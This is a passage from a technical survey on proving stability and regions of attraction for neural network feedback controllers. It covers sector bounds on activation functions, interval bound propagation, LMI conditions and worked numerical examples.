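Scaling can change the result of the test. Suppose V has 0.5 in both diagonal entries, 2 in the upper right and 0 in the lower left. Its largest singular value is 2.12, so the test fails without scaling. With D = diag(1, 10), the 2 becomes 0.2 and the largest singular value falls to 0.61, which proves global stability. When there are several layers, each has its own diagonal scaling and the singular values are multiplied together. Another criterion allows a full matrix in place of D. Such a matrix does not commute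 with Γ, so the bound has to include its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value.

The loop x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) − tanh(x(k)) fails the scaling test, as it must, because it has three equilibria and so cannot be globally stable. But the best bound that any scaling gives is a factor of 2.2 per step, while the worst possible gain, zero, gives only 1.2. The bound is loose because singular values do not depend on sign, so the test also covers a gain of −1, with which the controller would push the state away from zero.

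### Fitting the gains to the training data

Bendtsen and Trangbæk (2000) also modelled plants in *Transformation of Neural State Space Models into LFT Models*. They objected that the earlier work allowed for every response a neuron could give, although a trained network is a reliable model only in the region its training data covered.

They first shift the coordinates to an equilibrium, as in the previous section, which removes the biases from the equations. They then run the training data through the network and record how far each pre-activation moves from its equilibrium value. If the largest deviation is ξ_max, the two lines that bound the shifted activation only need to hold for deviations between −ξ_max and ξ_max.

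For a neuron with v = 1 at the equilibrium and deviations ξ between −1 and 1, the shifted activation is tanh(1 + ξ) − tanh(1). Its ratio to ξ ranges from 0.20 at ξ = 1 to 0.76 at ξ = −1. This range has a midpoint of 0.48 and a half-width of 0.28, compared with 0.5 and 0.5 for the full interval [0, 1], so the perturbation that the controller has to tolerate is a little over half as large.

They tested the method on a simulated induction motor. The controller had to regulate the shaft speed, and the designer's estimate of one motor parameter was 3% too low. They trained a network with 8 tanh neurons to model the motor, using 2,000 samples taken 5 milliseconds apart. They then designed a robust linear controller from the network's LFT by µ-synthesis. µ is the reciprocal of the size of the smallest perturbation that destabilizes the loop, so a value below 1 means that the loop stays stable under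 every perturbation of size up to 1. For comparison, they designed a second controller in the same way from a linear model of the motor, with no allowance for the nonlinearity.

Both controllers performed well near the operating point. After a change in the magnetizing current, the second controller almost destabilized the motor, while the robust one kept working over a wide range of states. This is evidence for including the nonlinearity in the design, but Bendtsen and Trangbæk did not compare their fitted bounds with the full interval (0, 1]. They base their claim to be far less conservative on the geometry. They also concede that a standard nonlinear motor controller might have done as well.

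The fitted bounds hold only while every pre-activation stays within its recorded range, a more basic weakness that Suykens and colleagues had already pointed out for their own narrower intervals. The µ test depends on this condition but does not prove it. A disturbance to the motor could push a pre-activation outside its range, and the stability result would then no longer apply.

### Learning controllers at Colorado State

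Kretchmar (2000), in *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory*, applied the gain form to a controller. An ordinary controller already stabilizes the plant, and a neural network with one hidden layer adds a correction to that controller's output. The network learns by reinforcement learning while the plant is running. Kretchmar used the network itself for control and replaced each tanh with a gain of 0.5 + 0.5δ only for the stability test.

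Because the weights change during learning, checking each new set of weights separately is not enough to show that the loop is stable. For example, suppose one linear system maps the state (x, y) to (2y, 0) at each step, and another maps it to (0, 2x). Each system on its own reaches zero in two steps, but the state of a loop that alternates between them can grow fourfold every two steps.

Kretchmar therefore gave every weight a range as well as a value. The algorithm widens all the ranges by a common factor until the stability test barely passes. The network then learns freely until an update would take some weight outside its range. At that point, learning stops and the algorithm computes new ranges around the current weights. The ranges do not affect what the network learns unless the weights approach the edge of the region the test can certify.

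Kretchmar also developed a version with integral quadratic constraints (IQCs), which are inequalities on a block's filtered input and output signals, summed over time. This version keeps tanh as the block and uses the facts that tanh is odd and has a slope between 0 and 1. A second IQC models the weights as slowly varying numbers. In Anderson, Young and colleagues' *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Static and Dynamic Stability*, one constant in this IQC limits how far the weights may move and another limits the learning rate.

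Kretchmar deliberately tuned the ordinary controller badly for a simulated mass with a spring and friction, and the network reduced the squared tracking error from 246.6 to 76.3. Learning without the stability test reached similar final performance, but during learning it produced a controller that made the mass oscillate indefinitely.

A simulated distillation column was a harder test. A distillation column separates two chemicals, and the controller adjusts two flows to regulate their concentrations. At steady state the column amplifies opposite changes in the two inputs about 197 times, but changes in the same direction only about 1.4 times, so small errors in the model matter a lot. The model allowed each input an error of up to 20%. To stand in for the real column, Kretchmar raised one input by 20% and lowered the other by 20%. The squared tracking errors were:

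| Controller | On the model | On the perturbed column |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupling controller, which inverts the model | 0.019 | 0.646 |
| Robust controller | 0.257 | 0.286 |
| Robust controller with learning network | not applicable | 0.243 |

The decoupling controller, which Anderson and colleagues call the nominal controller, performed by far the best on the model but the worst on the perturbed column. Adding the network of four hidden units to the robust controller reduced the error by a further 15%. This reduction took 500,000 simulated seconds of training and, according to Kretchmar, was considerably difficult to achieve. On a simulated heating coil, the improvement over a well-tuned ordinary controller was only 1.5%.

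The distillation run lacks the formal guarantee that the theory describes because Kretchmar used Matlab's µ test, which is valid only for perturbations that are linear and constant in time. The gains of a learning network are neither, and Kretchmar notes that one can construct unstable systems that pass the test. It still worked well in practice as an indicator, giving 1.2 for an unstable controller that appeared during unconstrained learning and 0.22 for the final controller from the constrained run. The IQC test covers changing gains, but its software was slower and available only as an unsupported beta. In 2007 the group published an IQC method for recurrent networks, which have internal memory.

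### A common form, and the revival after 2018

In 2011 and 2018, Kim, Ríos Patrón and Braatz returned to neural models of dynamical systems and described a "standard nonlinear operator form", which is the Lur'e system of the previous section, derived here from plant modelling. Several kinds of neural model had their own notation and stability criteria, but one set of LMIs could apply to all of them once they were written in this common form. Yin and colleagues cite the 2018 work as a test of global asymptotic stability that uses quadratic constraints and Lyapunov theory.

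By then, deep reinforcement learning had produced controllers much larger than those at Colorado State. Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*, argued that the earlier IQC analysis of small networks would not scale, because it needed every weight and had to recompute a safe region as the weights changed. Their method uses only bounds on the controller's partial derivatives, which limit how steeply each output can change with each input.

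Suppose the equilibrium is at zero and the slope of output i with respect to input j lies between two known limits, with midpoint cᵢⱼ and half-width rᵢⱼ. One can then write the output as a sum of contributions, uᵢ = Σⱼ qᵢⱼ, where each contribution satisfies

(qᵢⱼ − cᵢⱼxⱼ)² ≤ rᵢⱼ² xⱼ²

This again uses a midpoint and half-width, as the gain form does, but for the slopes of the whole network instead of the gains of single neurons. The pendulum controller of Yin and colleagues has 64 neurons but only two inputs and one output, so it would need two such inequalities.

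Separate bounds for each input-output pair are more informative than a single Lipschitz constant, which limits the overall ratio of output change to input change. Jin and Lavaei illustrate this with a function whose first output is tanh(0.5x₁) − ax₁, where a is unknown but at most 0.1 in size, and whose second output is sin(x₂). The function's smallest Lipschitz constant is 1. The partial derivatives also show that the first output's slope lies between −0.1 and 0.6, and that neither output depends on the other's input.

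A semidefinite program then tests whether every controller within the slope limits keeps the loop stable, meaning that exploration noise of finite energy produces an output of finite energy. If the test succeeds, the weights can change in any way during learning as long as the slopes stay within the limits, so the analysis does not need a range around each weight. Jin and Lavaei applied the method to simulated aircraft flying in formation and to frequency control in a power grid, and report high performance within the certified limits. However, because the method ignores the weights, the proof must cover every function with the same slope limits. They also assume that the linear part of the plant is stable without the network, which excludes plants that need the network to stabilize them.

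Fazlyab and colleagues applied quadratic constraints to the neurons of networks that were not used as controllers. *Stability Analysis of Complementarity Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) summarizes two uses. The first is to describe ReLUs by quadratic constraints and analyze a network's robustness with semidefinite programs. The second is to bound a network's Lipschitz constant, using the fact that common activation functions are gradients of convex functions. For a function of one variable, being such a gradient means that the function never decreases.

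Yin and colleagues also bound each neuron separately, but their network is a controller. They centre the bounds on the equilibrium and restrict them to a limited range, as Bendtsen and Trangbæk did. Control engineers had already used such local bounds for saturating actuators. The range now comes from a set of states around the equilibrium instead of from training data, and the same proof that uses the bounds also shows that trajectories starting in a certified ellipsoid never leave that set. In 2026 Biazetto and colleagues still used this procedure to compute the bounds for their tanh controller.

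## How are the activation functions bounded?

Once a network is in LFT form, only the activation block prevents a proof by linear algebra. The stability test therefore replaces the activation functions with inequalities that their inputs and outputs satisfy. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) explain in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* that this is sound because the real network satisfies the inequalities too, so any property that follows from them holds for it.

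Bounding the activation functions with inequalities makes the analysis conservative, as described earlier. *Reduced-Order Neural Network Synthesis with Robustness Guarantees* (Drummond, Turner and Duncan, 2021) attributes this conservatism to the other functions that satisfy the same inequalities. A simple inequality may even allow each neuron to have a different function, which can change at each time step. The proof then does not use the fact that all 64 neurons in the pendulum controller apply the same function.

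### Global and local sectors

The basic inequality is the sector bound. A function φ lies in the sector [α, β] if

(φ(v) − αv)(βv − φ(v)) ≥ 0

for every v. The product is non-negative only if φ(v) lies between αv and βv, so the graph of φ stays between two straight lines through the origin. The order of the lines reverses when v changes sign, and the product covers both cases in one inequality. Both tanh and ReLU lie in the sector [0, 1], where the inequality becomes w(v − w) ≥ 0 with w = φ(v). It is quadratic in v and w, like the change in a quadratic Lyapunov function, so the two can go into the same matrix.

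A global sector holds for every v, and for tanh its lower slope has to be 0 because tanh levels off. As explained above, that is useless for an unstable plant, since a lower slope of 0 allows a controller that does nothing. A local sector only has to hold on an interval. The ratio tanh(v)/v falls as v moves away from zero, so on [−r, r] the lower slope is

α = tanh(r)/r

and β remains 1. For r = 1, for example, α is 0.76. If the interval is not symmetric, the endpoint farther from zero determines α.

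In the earlier example with one state and one tanh unit, the proof requires α > 0.2 to offset the plant's growth of 20% per step. The lower slope tanh(r)/r falls to 0.2 just below r = 5, exactly where the true region of attraction ends, so the local sector adds no conservatism in this example.

A short interval tightens the sector less for ReLU. On any interval with zero inside it, the ratio max(0, v)/v takes the values 0 and 1, so the sector remains [0, 1]. The sector shrinks only if the neuron's input never changes sign. Fazlyab and colleagues use [1, 1] for a ReLU whose input is never negative and [0, 0] for one whose input is always negative. In both cases, the sector inequality describes the neuron exactly.

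### Sectors around an equilibrium

If a neuron has a nonzero pre-activation vₑ at the equilibrium, the two lines should pass through the point (vₑ, φ(vₑ)) instead of the origin. Yin and colleagues call this an offset local sector:

(Δw − αΔv)(βΔv − Δw) ≥ 0 for all v in [v̲, v̄]

where Δv = v − vₑ, Δw = φ(v) − φ(vₑ), and the interval contains vₑ. The slopes α and β now bound the slope of every chord from the equilibrium point to another point on the graph. For tanh, α is the smaller of the slopes of the two chords to the ends of the interval. Yin and colleagues give β = 1 as a simple upper slope and note that it can be lower. For example, no chord of tanh from vₑ = 1 is steeper than 0.82, however long the interval.

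The small ReLU network with the corrected bias shows how much the position of the equilibrium matters. Its three neurons have vₑ = 0, 0.5 and 0.125. For states between −1 and 1, their sectors are:

- **First neuron:** [0, 1]. Its corner is exactly at the equilibrium, so no shorter interval would help.
- **Second neuron:** [0.5, 1]. Its pre-activation ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, and the chord from 0.5 to −0.5 has slope 0.5.
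- **Third neuron:** [1, 1]. It receives a sum of non-negative outputs with positive weights, so it never switches off.

A slope restriction also gives an offset sector. It limits the slope of the chord between any two points on the graph, so the same limits hold around every possible equilibrium. Calafiore and El Ghaoui use such a condition when the equilibrium is not at zero. It is convenient but less precise than a sector for one known equilibrium. On [−1, 1], for example, chords of tanh can have slopes close to 0.42, the slope of the curve at either end, but a chord that starts at the origin has a slope of at least 0.76.

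### One constraint for the whole block

The proof needs a single inequality for all the neurons together. To get one, multiply each neuron's sector inequality by a number λᵢ ≥ 0, called its multiplier, and add them up:

Σᵢ λᵢ (Δwᵢ − αᵢΔvᵢ)(βᵢΔvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≥ 0

As long as every pre-activation lies in its interval, each product is non-negative, and so is any sum of the products weighted by non-negative multipliers. A negative multiplier would reverse one of the inequalities, and the combined inequality could then fail for the real network.

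Write Λ, A and B for the diagonal matrices of the λᵢ, αᵢ and βᵢ. Doubling the sum gives the matrix form

(Δv, Δw)ᵀ [ −2ABΛ, (A+B)Λ ; (A+B)Λ, −2Λ ] (Δv, Δw) ≥ 0

where the semicolon separates the two block rows. The matrix is linear in the multipliers, so a semidefinite program can choose them along with the Lyapunov matrix P. This works only if the α's and β's are already known, because otherwise the matrix would contain products of unknowns.

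The choice of multipliers matters because the sum is weaker than the separate inequalities. For example, if two neurons in the sector [0, 1] both have Δv = 1, an output of 0.5 is possible but an output of 1.2 is not, because it exceeds the input. For this pair of outputs, the two products are 0.25 and −0.24, so with both multipliers equal to 1 the sum is 0.01 and the constraint allows the pair. Doubling the second multiplier makes the sum −0.23, which excludes it. The solver has to find one set of multipliers that excludes enough impossible outputs for the proof to succeed.

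One could also give all the neurons in a layer the same multiplier. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, describe this option for a related problem, bounding a network's Lipschitz constant. It leaves fewer unknowns to solve for but makes the bound somewhat less accurate. They also prove that narrowing a neuron's slope limits never worsens the best bound their matrix inequality can give.

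At the other extreme, *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2021) treats the network as a single map and uses an LMI to certify a quadratic bound on that map over a chosen region. Its examples include a network that approximates a model predictive controller, which plans ahead by solving an optimization problem at each step.

### Interval bound propagation

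Local sectors require an interval for every pre-activation. Yin and colleagues choose intervals around the equilibrium for the first layer and compute those for later layers by interval bound propagation. Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025) credit this method to Gowal and colleagues (2018) in *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)*. Biazetto and colleagues start one step earlier, with a box that contains the permitted states.

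Suppose that output wⱼ of one layer lies within rⱼ of a centre cⱼ. A neuron in the next layer with weights yⱼ and bias b then has a pre-activation between

v̲ = Σⱼ yⱼcⱼ + b − Σⱼ |yⱼ| rⱼ

and

v̄ = Σⱼ yⱼcⱼ + b + Σⱼ |yⱼ| rⱼ

The upper limit is reached when each wⱼ takes its highest value if its weight is positive and its lowest value if its weight is negative. If the activation function never decreases, applying it to v̲ and v̄ gives the interval for the neuron's output, and the calculation moves on to the next layer. The method takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

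For an example, take the weights of the small network, W₁ = (1, −1) and W₂ = (0.5, 0.25), but use tanh, no biases and states between −1 and 1. Both first-layer pre-activations lie in [−1, 1], so both outputs lie within 0.762 of zero. The second-layer pre-activation is therefore at most

0.5 × 0.762 + 0.25 × 0.762 = 0.571

in size. Its true range is much smaller. The first layer computes tanh(x) and tanh(−x), which always have opposite signs, so the second-layer pre-activation is 0.5 tanh(x) − 0.25 tanh(x) = 0.25 tanh(x), which is at most 0.190 in size. The method's limit is three times too large because it treats the two outputs as independent and lets both equal 0.762 at once.

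The error has little effect here because tanh is nearly linear over both intervals. The lower sector slope is tanh(0.571)/0.571 = 0.90 instead of 0.99. But if the second-layer weights were ten times as large, the limits would be 5.71 and 1.90, and the lower slope would be 0.18 instead of 0.50. In deeper networks, an interval that is too wide also widens the intervals in later layers.

Finding the tightest intervals is in general an intractable optimization problem, as *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) notes, but several methods give tighter ones than plain interval propagation at a higher cost:

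- **Splitting the states into cells.** *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) runs interval propagation separately on each cell. In the example, cutting the range of states at zero is enough to make the signs of the two outputs known.
- **Linear bounds.** *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025) bounds each signal by multiples of the network's input instead of by constants. When x is positive, the two first-layer outputs lie between 0.762x and x and between −x and −0.762x, so their opposite signs carry through to the next layer.
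- **Lipschitz bounds.** Xu and Sivaranjani compute each pre-activation at the centre of the input region, then bound how far it can move by multiplying the region's radius by a bound on its slope.

For the second-layer neuron in the example, they would give:

| Method | Largest pre-activation | Lower sector slope |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 0.571 | 0.90 |
| Interval propagation on two cells | 0.381 | 0.95 |
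| Linear bounds | 0.310 | 0.97 |
| Lipschitz bound, if the slope bound is exact | 0.250 | 0.98 |
| True range | 0.190 | 0.99 |

Certifying a larger region requires looser sector bounds on the neurons, and better interval propagation cannot prevent this. Extending the range of states from [−1, 1] to [−3, 3] lowers the first-layer sector slopes from 0.76 to 0.33, even though the first-layer intervals are exact.

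### Which activation functions fit

Most common activation functions have both a sector around zero and finite slope limits. The slope limits matter when the equilibrium is elsewhere, since they give a valid sector around any point:

| Activation function | Global sector around zero | Slope limits |
|---|---|---|
| tanh | [0, 1] | 0 to 1 |
| ReLU | [0, 1] | 0 to 1 |
| Leaky ReLU, max(av, v) with 0 < a < 1 | [a, 1] | a to 1 |
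| Sigmoid minus 0.5 | [0, 0.25] | 0 to 0.25 |
| Swish, v/(1 + e^(−v)) | [0, 1] | −0.10 to 1.10 |
| GELU, vΦ(v) | [0, 1] | −0.13 to 1.13 |

Shifted so that φ(0) = 0, the sigmoid equals ½ tanh(v/2), so the formulas for tanh apply after rescaling. Fazlyab and colleagues list the sigmoid's slope limits as 0 and 1, which is valid, but an upper limit of ¼ is enough.

Leaky ReLU has a positive lower slope a everywhere, so its sector excludes the zero function even when the input v is not restricted to a local interval. However, a typical slope of a = 0.01 is rarely enough to stabilize an unstable plant. Drummond and colleagues note that leaky ReLU can also be written as a linear term plus a ReLU, av + (1 − a)max(0, v). The linear term can then move into the interconnection matrix.

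A function can lie in a sector without having finite slope limits. Hardshrink outputs zero for small inputs and leaves larger ones unchanged, so it lies in the sector [0, 1] around zero. But it jumps at the thresholds between small and large inputs, and *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) excludes it from its method because its slope limits are infinite.

GELU and swish are smooth functions that resemble ReLU, but they dip below zero for negative inputs, so they are not monotone. This causes no difficulty in finding a sector bound around zero. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) writes both as v times a gate, an increasing function with values between 0 and 1. For GELU, the gate is Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The gate equals φ(v)/v, so its values at the ends of an interval give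 the local sector. For swish on [−1, 1], this sector is [0.27, 0.73].

Around other equilibria, a chord can slope downwards or be steeper than 1, and the slope limits cover both cases. For GELU, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives these limits from the fact that the slopes at v and −v add up to 1. The steepest slope is 1.129, at v = √2, so the lowest is −0.129, at v = −√2. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) finds the exact slope limits on an interval by checking only its endpoints and whichever of ±√2 lie inside it. For an equilibrium at vₑ = 1 and the interval [0, 2], these limits give the sector [0.50, 1.13]. Calculating the chords from vₑ directly gives a narrower sector, [0.84, 1.12].

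Interval bound propagation also needs a change for these functions, because the lowest output may occur inside the input interval. Swish has a minimum of about −0.28 near v = −1.28, according to *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024). On [−2, 0], using only the endpoints would give outputs from −0.24 to 0 and miss the minimum. The intervals for later layers could then be too narrow, and a stability proof based on them would be invalid. Using the function's minimum as the lower bound whenever it occurs inside the input interval fixes this.

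## How does the representation prove stability and a region of attraction?

Given the sector inequalities, the proof needs a quadratic Lyapunov function that decreases whenever they hold. Local sectors hold only near the equilibrium, so a proof that uses them must also show that the state stays there. The first theorem of Yin and colleagues meets both requirements.

### The theorem

Stack the deviations of the state and the activation outputs into one vector, ξ = (x̃, w̃). The equations of the closed loop are then

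x̃(k+1) = G ξ(k), where G = [A + B N_ux, B N_uw]

ṽ(k) = Z ξ(k), where Z = [N_vx, N_vw]

Choose a bound dᵢ for each neuron in the first layer. Then compute local sectors [αᵢ, βᵢ] for all the neurons in the network, valid whenever every first-layer pre-activation is within dᵢ of its equilibrium value. Write sᵢ(ξ) for the sector product of neuron i:

sᵢ(ξ) = (w̃ᵢ − αᵢṽᵢ)(βᵢṽᵢ − w̃ᵢ)

Suppose that there are a positive definite matrix P and multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 that satisfy two conditions. The first is the main LMI:

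(Gξ)ᵀP(Gξ) − x̃ᵀPx̃ + Σᵢ λᵢ sᵢ(ξ) < 0 for every ξ ≠ 0

The second is the containment LMI, one for each first-layer neuron, where W₁ᵢ is row i of W₁:

[ dᵢ², W₁ᵢ ; W₁ᵢᵀ, P ] ≥ 0

Then the equilibrium is asymptotically stable, and the ellipsoid x̃ᵀPx̃ ≤ 1 lies inside its region of attraction.

For a linear plant with two states and a network the size of the pendulum controller, the matrix in the main LMI is 66 × 66. There are also 32 containment conditions of size 3 × 3. The solver finds values for 67 unknowns, three in P and 64 multipliers.

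### The proof

The first two terms of the main LMI are V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)), the change in the Lyapunov function V(x) = x̃ᵀPx̃ over one step. This change must be negative for every nonzero ξ that satisfies the sector inequalities.

The sum of the quadratic constraints, weighted by their multipliers, is non-negative for every ξ that satisfies the constraints. The main LMI makes the change in V plus this sum negative, so the change in V must be negative. This step, called the S-procedure, uses a single matrix inequality in place of the condition that one quadratic is negative whenever the others are non-negative.

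If ξ violates a sector inequality, the sum can be negative, and the main LMI then allows V to rise. With the multipliers, V therefore doesn't have to fall at points that the network can't reach. With a single sector inequality, the S-procedure adds no conservatism, because a suitable multiplier exists whenever V falls at every nonzero ξ that satisfies the inequality. With several inequalities, there may be no multipliers that prove V falls wherever they all hold, even if it does.

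The containment LMI keeps the ellipsoid where the sectors are valid. Within the ellipsoid, the largest value of |W₁ᵢx̃| is the square root of W₁ᵢP⁻¹W₁ᵢᵀ. By the Schur complement, the containment LMI is equivalent to

W₁ᵢ P⁻¹ W₁ᵢᵀ ≤ dᵢ²

so no state in the ellipsoid moves a first-layer pre-activation by more than dᵢ. The later layers need no conditions of their own, because interval bound propagation has already derived their intervals from those of the first layer.

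The argument might look circular at this point. V falls if the sectors are valid, the sectors are valid if the state is in the ellipsoid, and the state stays in the ellipsoid if V falls. Induction over time steps removes the circle. Suppose that x(k) is in the ellipsoid. Then:

1. The containment LMI puts every first-layer pre-activation at step k within its bound, so all the sector inequalities hold at step k.
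2. The main LMI then gives V(x(k+1)) ≤ V(x(k)) ≤ 1.
3. Hence x(k+1) is also in the ellipsoid, and the same reasoning applies at step k+1.

Each round uses the sectors only at the current step, where the previous round has already shown that they hold. The trajectory starts in the ellipsoid by assumption, so it never leaves.

Because the main LMI is strict, there is some ε > 0 for which V falls by at least ε|x̃(k)|² at every step, so the earlier Lyapunov argument gives convergence.

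Even if V falls throughout the region where the sectors hold, a trajectory can leave that region, and the proof doesn't cover what happens next. For example, the linear system that maps (x, y) to (2y, 0) lowers V = x² + 5y² at every nonzero state, since the new value is 4y². But suppose the description of the system were valid only in the box |x| ≤ 1, |y| ≤ 1. The state (0, 1) is in this box and the next state, (2, 0), is outside it, even though V has fallen from 5 to 4. The ellipse x² + 5y² ≤ 1 lies inside the box, and no trajectory that starts in the ellipse can leave it, because V never rises.

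The requirement that P be positive definite also matters. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) illustrates this with the unstable system x(k+1) = 2x(k) on a small interval around zero. A function with a local maximum at the equilibrium can satisfy the decrease condition there. For example, −x² decreases at every step because the state moves away from zero.

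### One neuron, worked through

Take the plant x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) + u(k) again, this time with the weaker controller u = −0.8 tanh(x). The pre-activation is x itself, so with w = tanh(x) the closed loop is

x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) − 0.8 w(k)

With P = 1, the change in V is

(1.2x − 0.8w)² − x² = 0.44x² − 1.92xw + 0.64w²

The sector [a, 1] contributes λ(w − ax)(x − w). Adding the two gives a quadratic in x and w with the matrix

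[ 0.44 − λa, −0.96 + λ(1 + a)/2 ; −0.96 + λ(1 + a)/2, 0.64 − λ ]

The test succeeds if some λ makes this matrix negative definite. With the global sector [0, 1], a is zero and the upper left entry is 0.44 for every λ. A negative definite matrix can't have a positive number on its diagonal, so the test fails. Changing P does not help, since with one state it only rescales the problem.

Now let a = 0.3 and λ = 1.6. The matrix becomes

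[ −0.04, 0.08 ; 0.08, −0.96 ]

This matrix has negative diagonal entries and a determinant of 0.032, so it is negative definite. The lower slope of 0.3 is valid for |x| ≤ 3.32, since tanh(x)/x stays above 0.3 there. The containment LMI with d = 3.32 then requires P ≥ 1/3.32² = 0.091. Multiplying P and λ by the same positive number does not affect the main LMI, so P = 0.091 and λ = 0.145 satisfy both conditions. The ellipsoid x̃ᵀPx̃ ≤ 1 is the interval |x| ≤ 3.32, and the theorem certifies the whole interval as a region of attraction.

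The true region of attraction ends where the controller only just cancels the plant's growth, at 0.2x = 0.8 tanh(x). This means tanh(x)/x = 0.25, which happens at x = 3.997. The certified interval approaches this limit as a falls towards 0.25:

| Lower slope a | A multiplier that works, with P = 1 | Certified interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | \|x\| ≤ 1.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | \|x\| ≤ 3.32 |
| 0.26 | 2.2 | \|x\| ≤ 3.84 |
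| 0.251 | 2.14 | \|x\| ≤ 3.98 |
| 0.25 or less | none | none |

This result is near-perfect only because there is one state and one neuron. The S-procedure then involves a single inequality, and every ellipsoid is an interval.

Calafiore and El Ghaoui also obtain a rate of convergence by replacing x̃ᵀPx̃ in the main LMI with ρ²x̃ᵀPx̃ for some ρ below 1, which proves that V(x(k)) is at most ρ²ᵏ times its starting value. In the example with a = 0.3, the smallest possible ρ is 1.2 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.96. From x = 3.32, this guarantees that the state is below 0.1 after 86 steps. The actual loop takes only 12 steps, because the 4% reduction per step is the worst case over the whole interval and the controller shrinks the state by a much larger fraction closer to zero.

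### Every fixed gain in the box

The failure with the sector [0, 1] is an instance of a general rule. Pick any fixed gain gᵢ between αᵢ and βᵢ for each neuron, and replace the activation functions by w̃ᵢ = gᵢṽᵢ. Each sector product becomes (gᵢ − αᵢ)(βᵢ − gᵢ)ṽᵢ², which is never negative, so these straight lines satisfy the same inequalities as the real activations. If D is the diagonal matrix of the gains, the network reduces to the matrix

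K_D = N_ux + N_uw D (I − N_vw D)⁻¹ N_vx

which is the LFT formula from the start of the report, now with numbers in the block. The main LMI then implies

(A + B K_D)ᵀ P (A + B K_D) − P < 0

The linear closed loop A + B K_D must therefore be stable for every choice of gains in the box, and the same P must prove stability for every choice.

The zero function, the obstacle described earlier, is the special case D = 0, which leaves A + B N_ux. A global sector that contains zero therefore can't certify an unstable plant unless the controller has a linear bypass N_ux that stabilizes the plant by itself. The same restriction follows directly from the upper left block of the main LMI. Gyotoku, Yuno and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Destabilizing Nonlinearities in Absolute Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Feedback Systems*, point out that with slopes between 0 and 1 this block reduces to AᵀPA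 − P < 0, where A now denotes the state matrix of the linear part.

The global test correctly fails for a tanh network without a bypass, because the network's output is bounded and no bounded input can stabilize an exponentially unstable plant from every starting state.

With ReLUs, however, the test can reject a controller that stabilizes the system. Two ReLU units can implement u = −max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which equals −x. The closed loop is then x(k+1) = 0.2x(k), which converges quickly from any initial state. But each unit has the sector [0, 1] on any interval around zero, so the test must cover the case where both units output zero at once. In that case the loop would be x(k+1) = 1.2x(k), which is unstable, so the test fails.

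The theorem can't certify any unstable plant controlled by a ReLU network without biases, however small the region, because every first-layer neuron has its corner at the equilibrium and a whole layer of zero gains is enough to disconnect the controller. The real loop with such a network also behaves the same at every scale, since multiplying the starting state by a positive number multiplies the entire trajectory by that number. Nishinaka, Saeki and colleagues (2024) prove in *Stability Analysis of Feedback Systems with ReLU Nonlinearities via Semialgebraic Set Representation* that local and global asymptotic stability are equivalent for continuous-time ReLU loops without biases.

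There are several ways to keep the dangerous gains out of the box:

- **Local sectors.** For tanh these have positive lower slopes, as in the example.
- **A linear bypass.** The controller u = −0.5x − 0.3 tanh(x) has the same slope at zero as −0.8 tanh(x). With the global sector [0, 1], P = 1 and λ = 0.42, its test matrix is diagonal with entries −0.51 and −0.33, which proves global stability. The price is that the input is no longer bounded.
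- **Leaky ReLU with a steep lower slope.** Calafiore and El Ghaoui certify the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) globally with two leaky ReLU units of lower slope 0.5 and no bypass. Without feedback between the hidden units, their controller is u = −0.7φ(x) + 0.7φ(−x). Gains between 0.5 and 1 multiply the state by something between −0.2 and 0.5 per step, so every choice is stable.

Calafiore and El Ghaoui conclude that global sector tests can be conservative for unstable plants, especially with ReLU or saturation, and that these cases need regional or more detailed arguments.

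The rule also shows that the result depends on the network's weights, not only on the function the network computes. Suppose training produced u = −4 tanh(x) + 3.2 tanh(x), with two separate neurons. This equals −0.8 tanh(x), but the test lets the two gains differ. If the first gain is a and the second is 1, the state is multiplied by 1.2 − 4a + 3.2 = 4.4 − 4a, which is below 1 only if a exceeds 0.85. The certified interval can then reach at most |x| = 0.74, compared with 3.98 for the single neuron. Many large weights that nearly cancel will shrink the certified interval of a trained network in the same way.

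An engineer can use this rule as a quick check before running the solver, by choosing some gains in the box, such as all the lower slopes, and computing the eigenvalues of A + B K_D. If any result is unstable, the main LMI has no solution. Even if all the fixed gains are stable, a common P may not exist, because the gains may change from step to step and this can destabilize the loop, as in the earlier example of two alternating linear systems.

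### Choosing the bounds and the ellipsoid

The solver finds P and the multipliers, but the analyst must choose the first-layer bounds dᵢ beforehand. Yin and colleagues note that smaller bounds tighten the sectors but confine the ellipsoid to a smaller region. In the one-neuron example, the certified interval grows steadily with d until d reaches 3.997, and then the test fails.

The sector slopes have to be known before the solver runs, so Yin and colleagues suggest setting all the dᵢ equal to one number δ, trying a grid of values up to the largest for which the LMIs have a solution, and keeping the value that gives the largest ellipsoid. Each grid point needs its own semidefinite program, but the runs are independent. For a simulated car, with only sector bounds describing the activations, the largest feasible δ was 0.67, and they used 0.6. For the pendulum they used 0.1.

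Using one δ for all neurons keeps the search one-dimensional, at some cost. Consider two separate loops that the theorem treats as a single plant with two states:

x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) − 0.8 tanh(x(k))

y(k+1) = 1.1 y(k) − 0.5 tanh(y(k))

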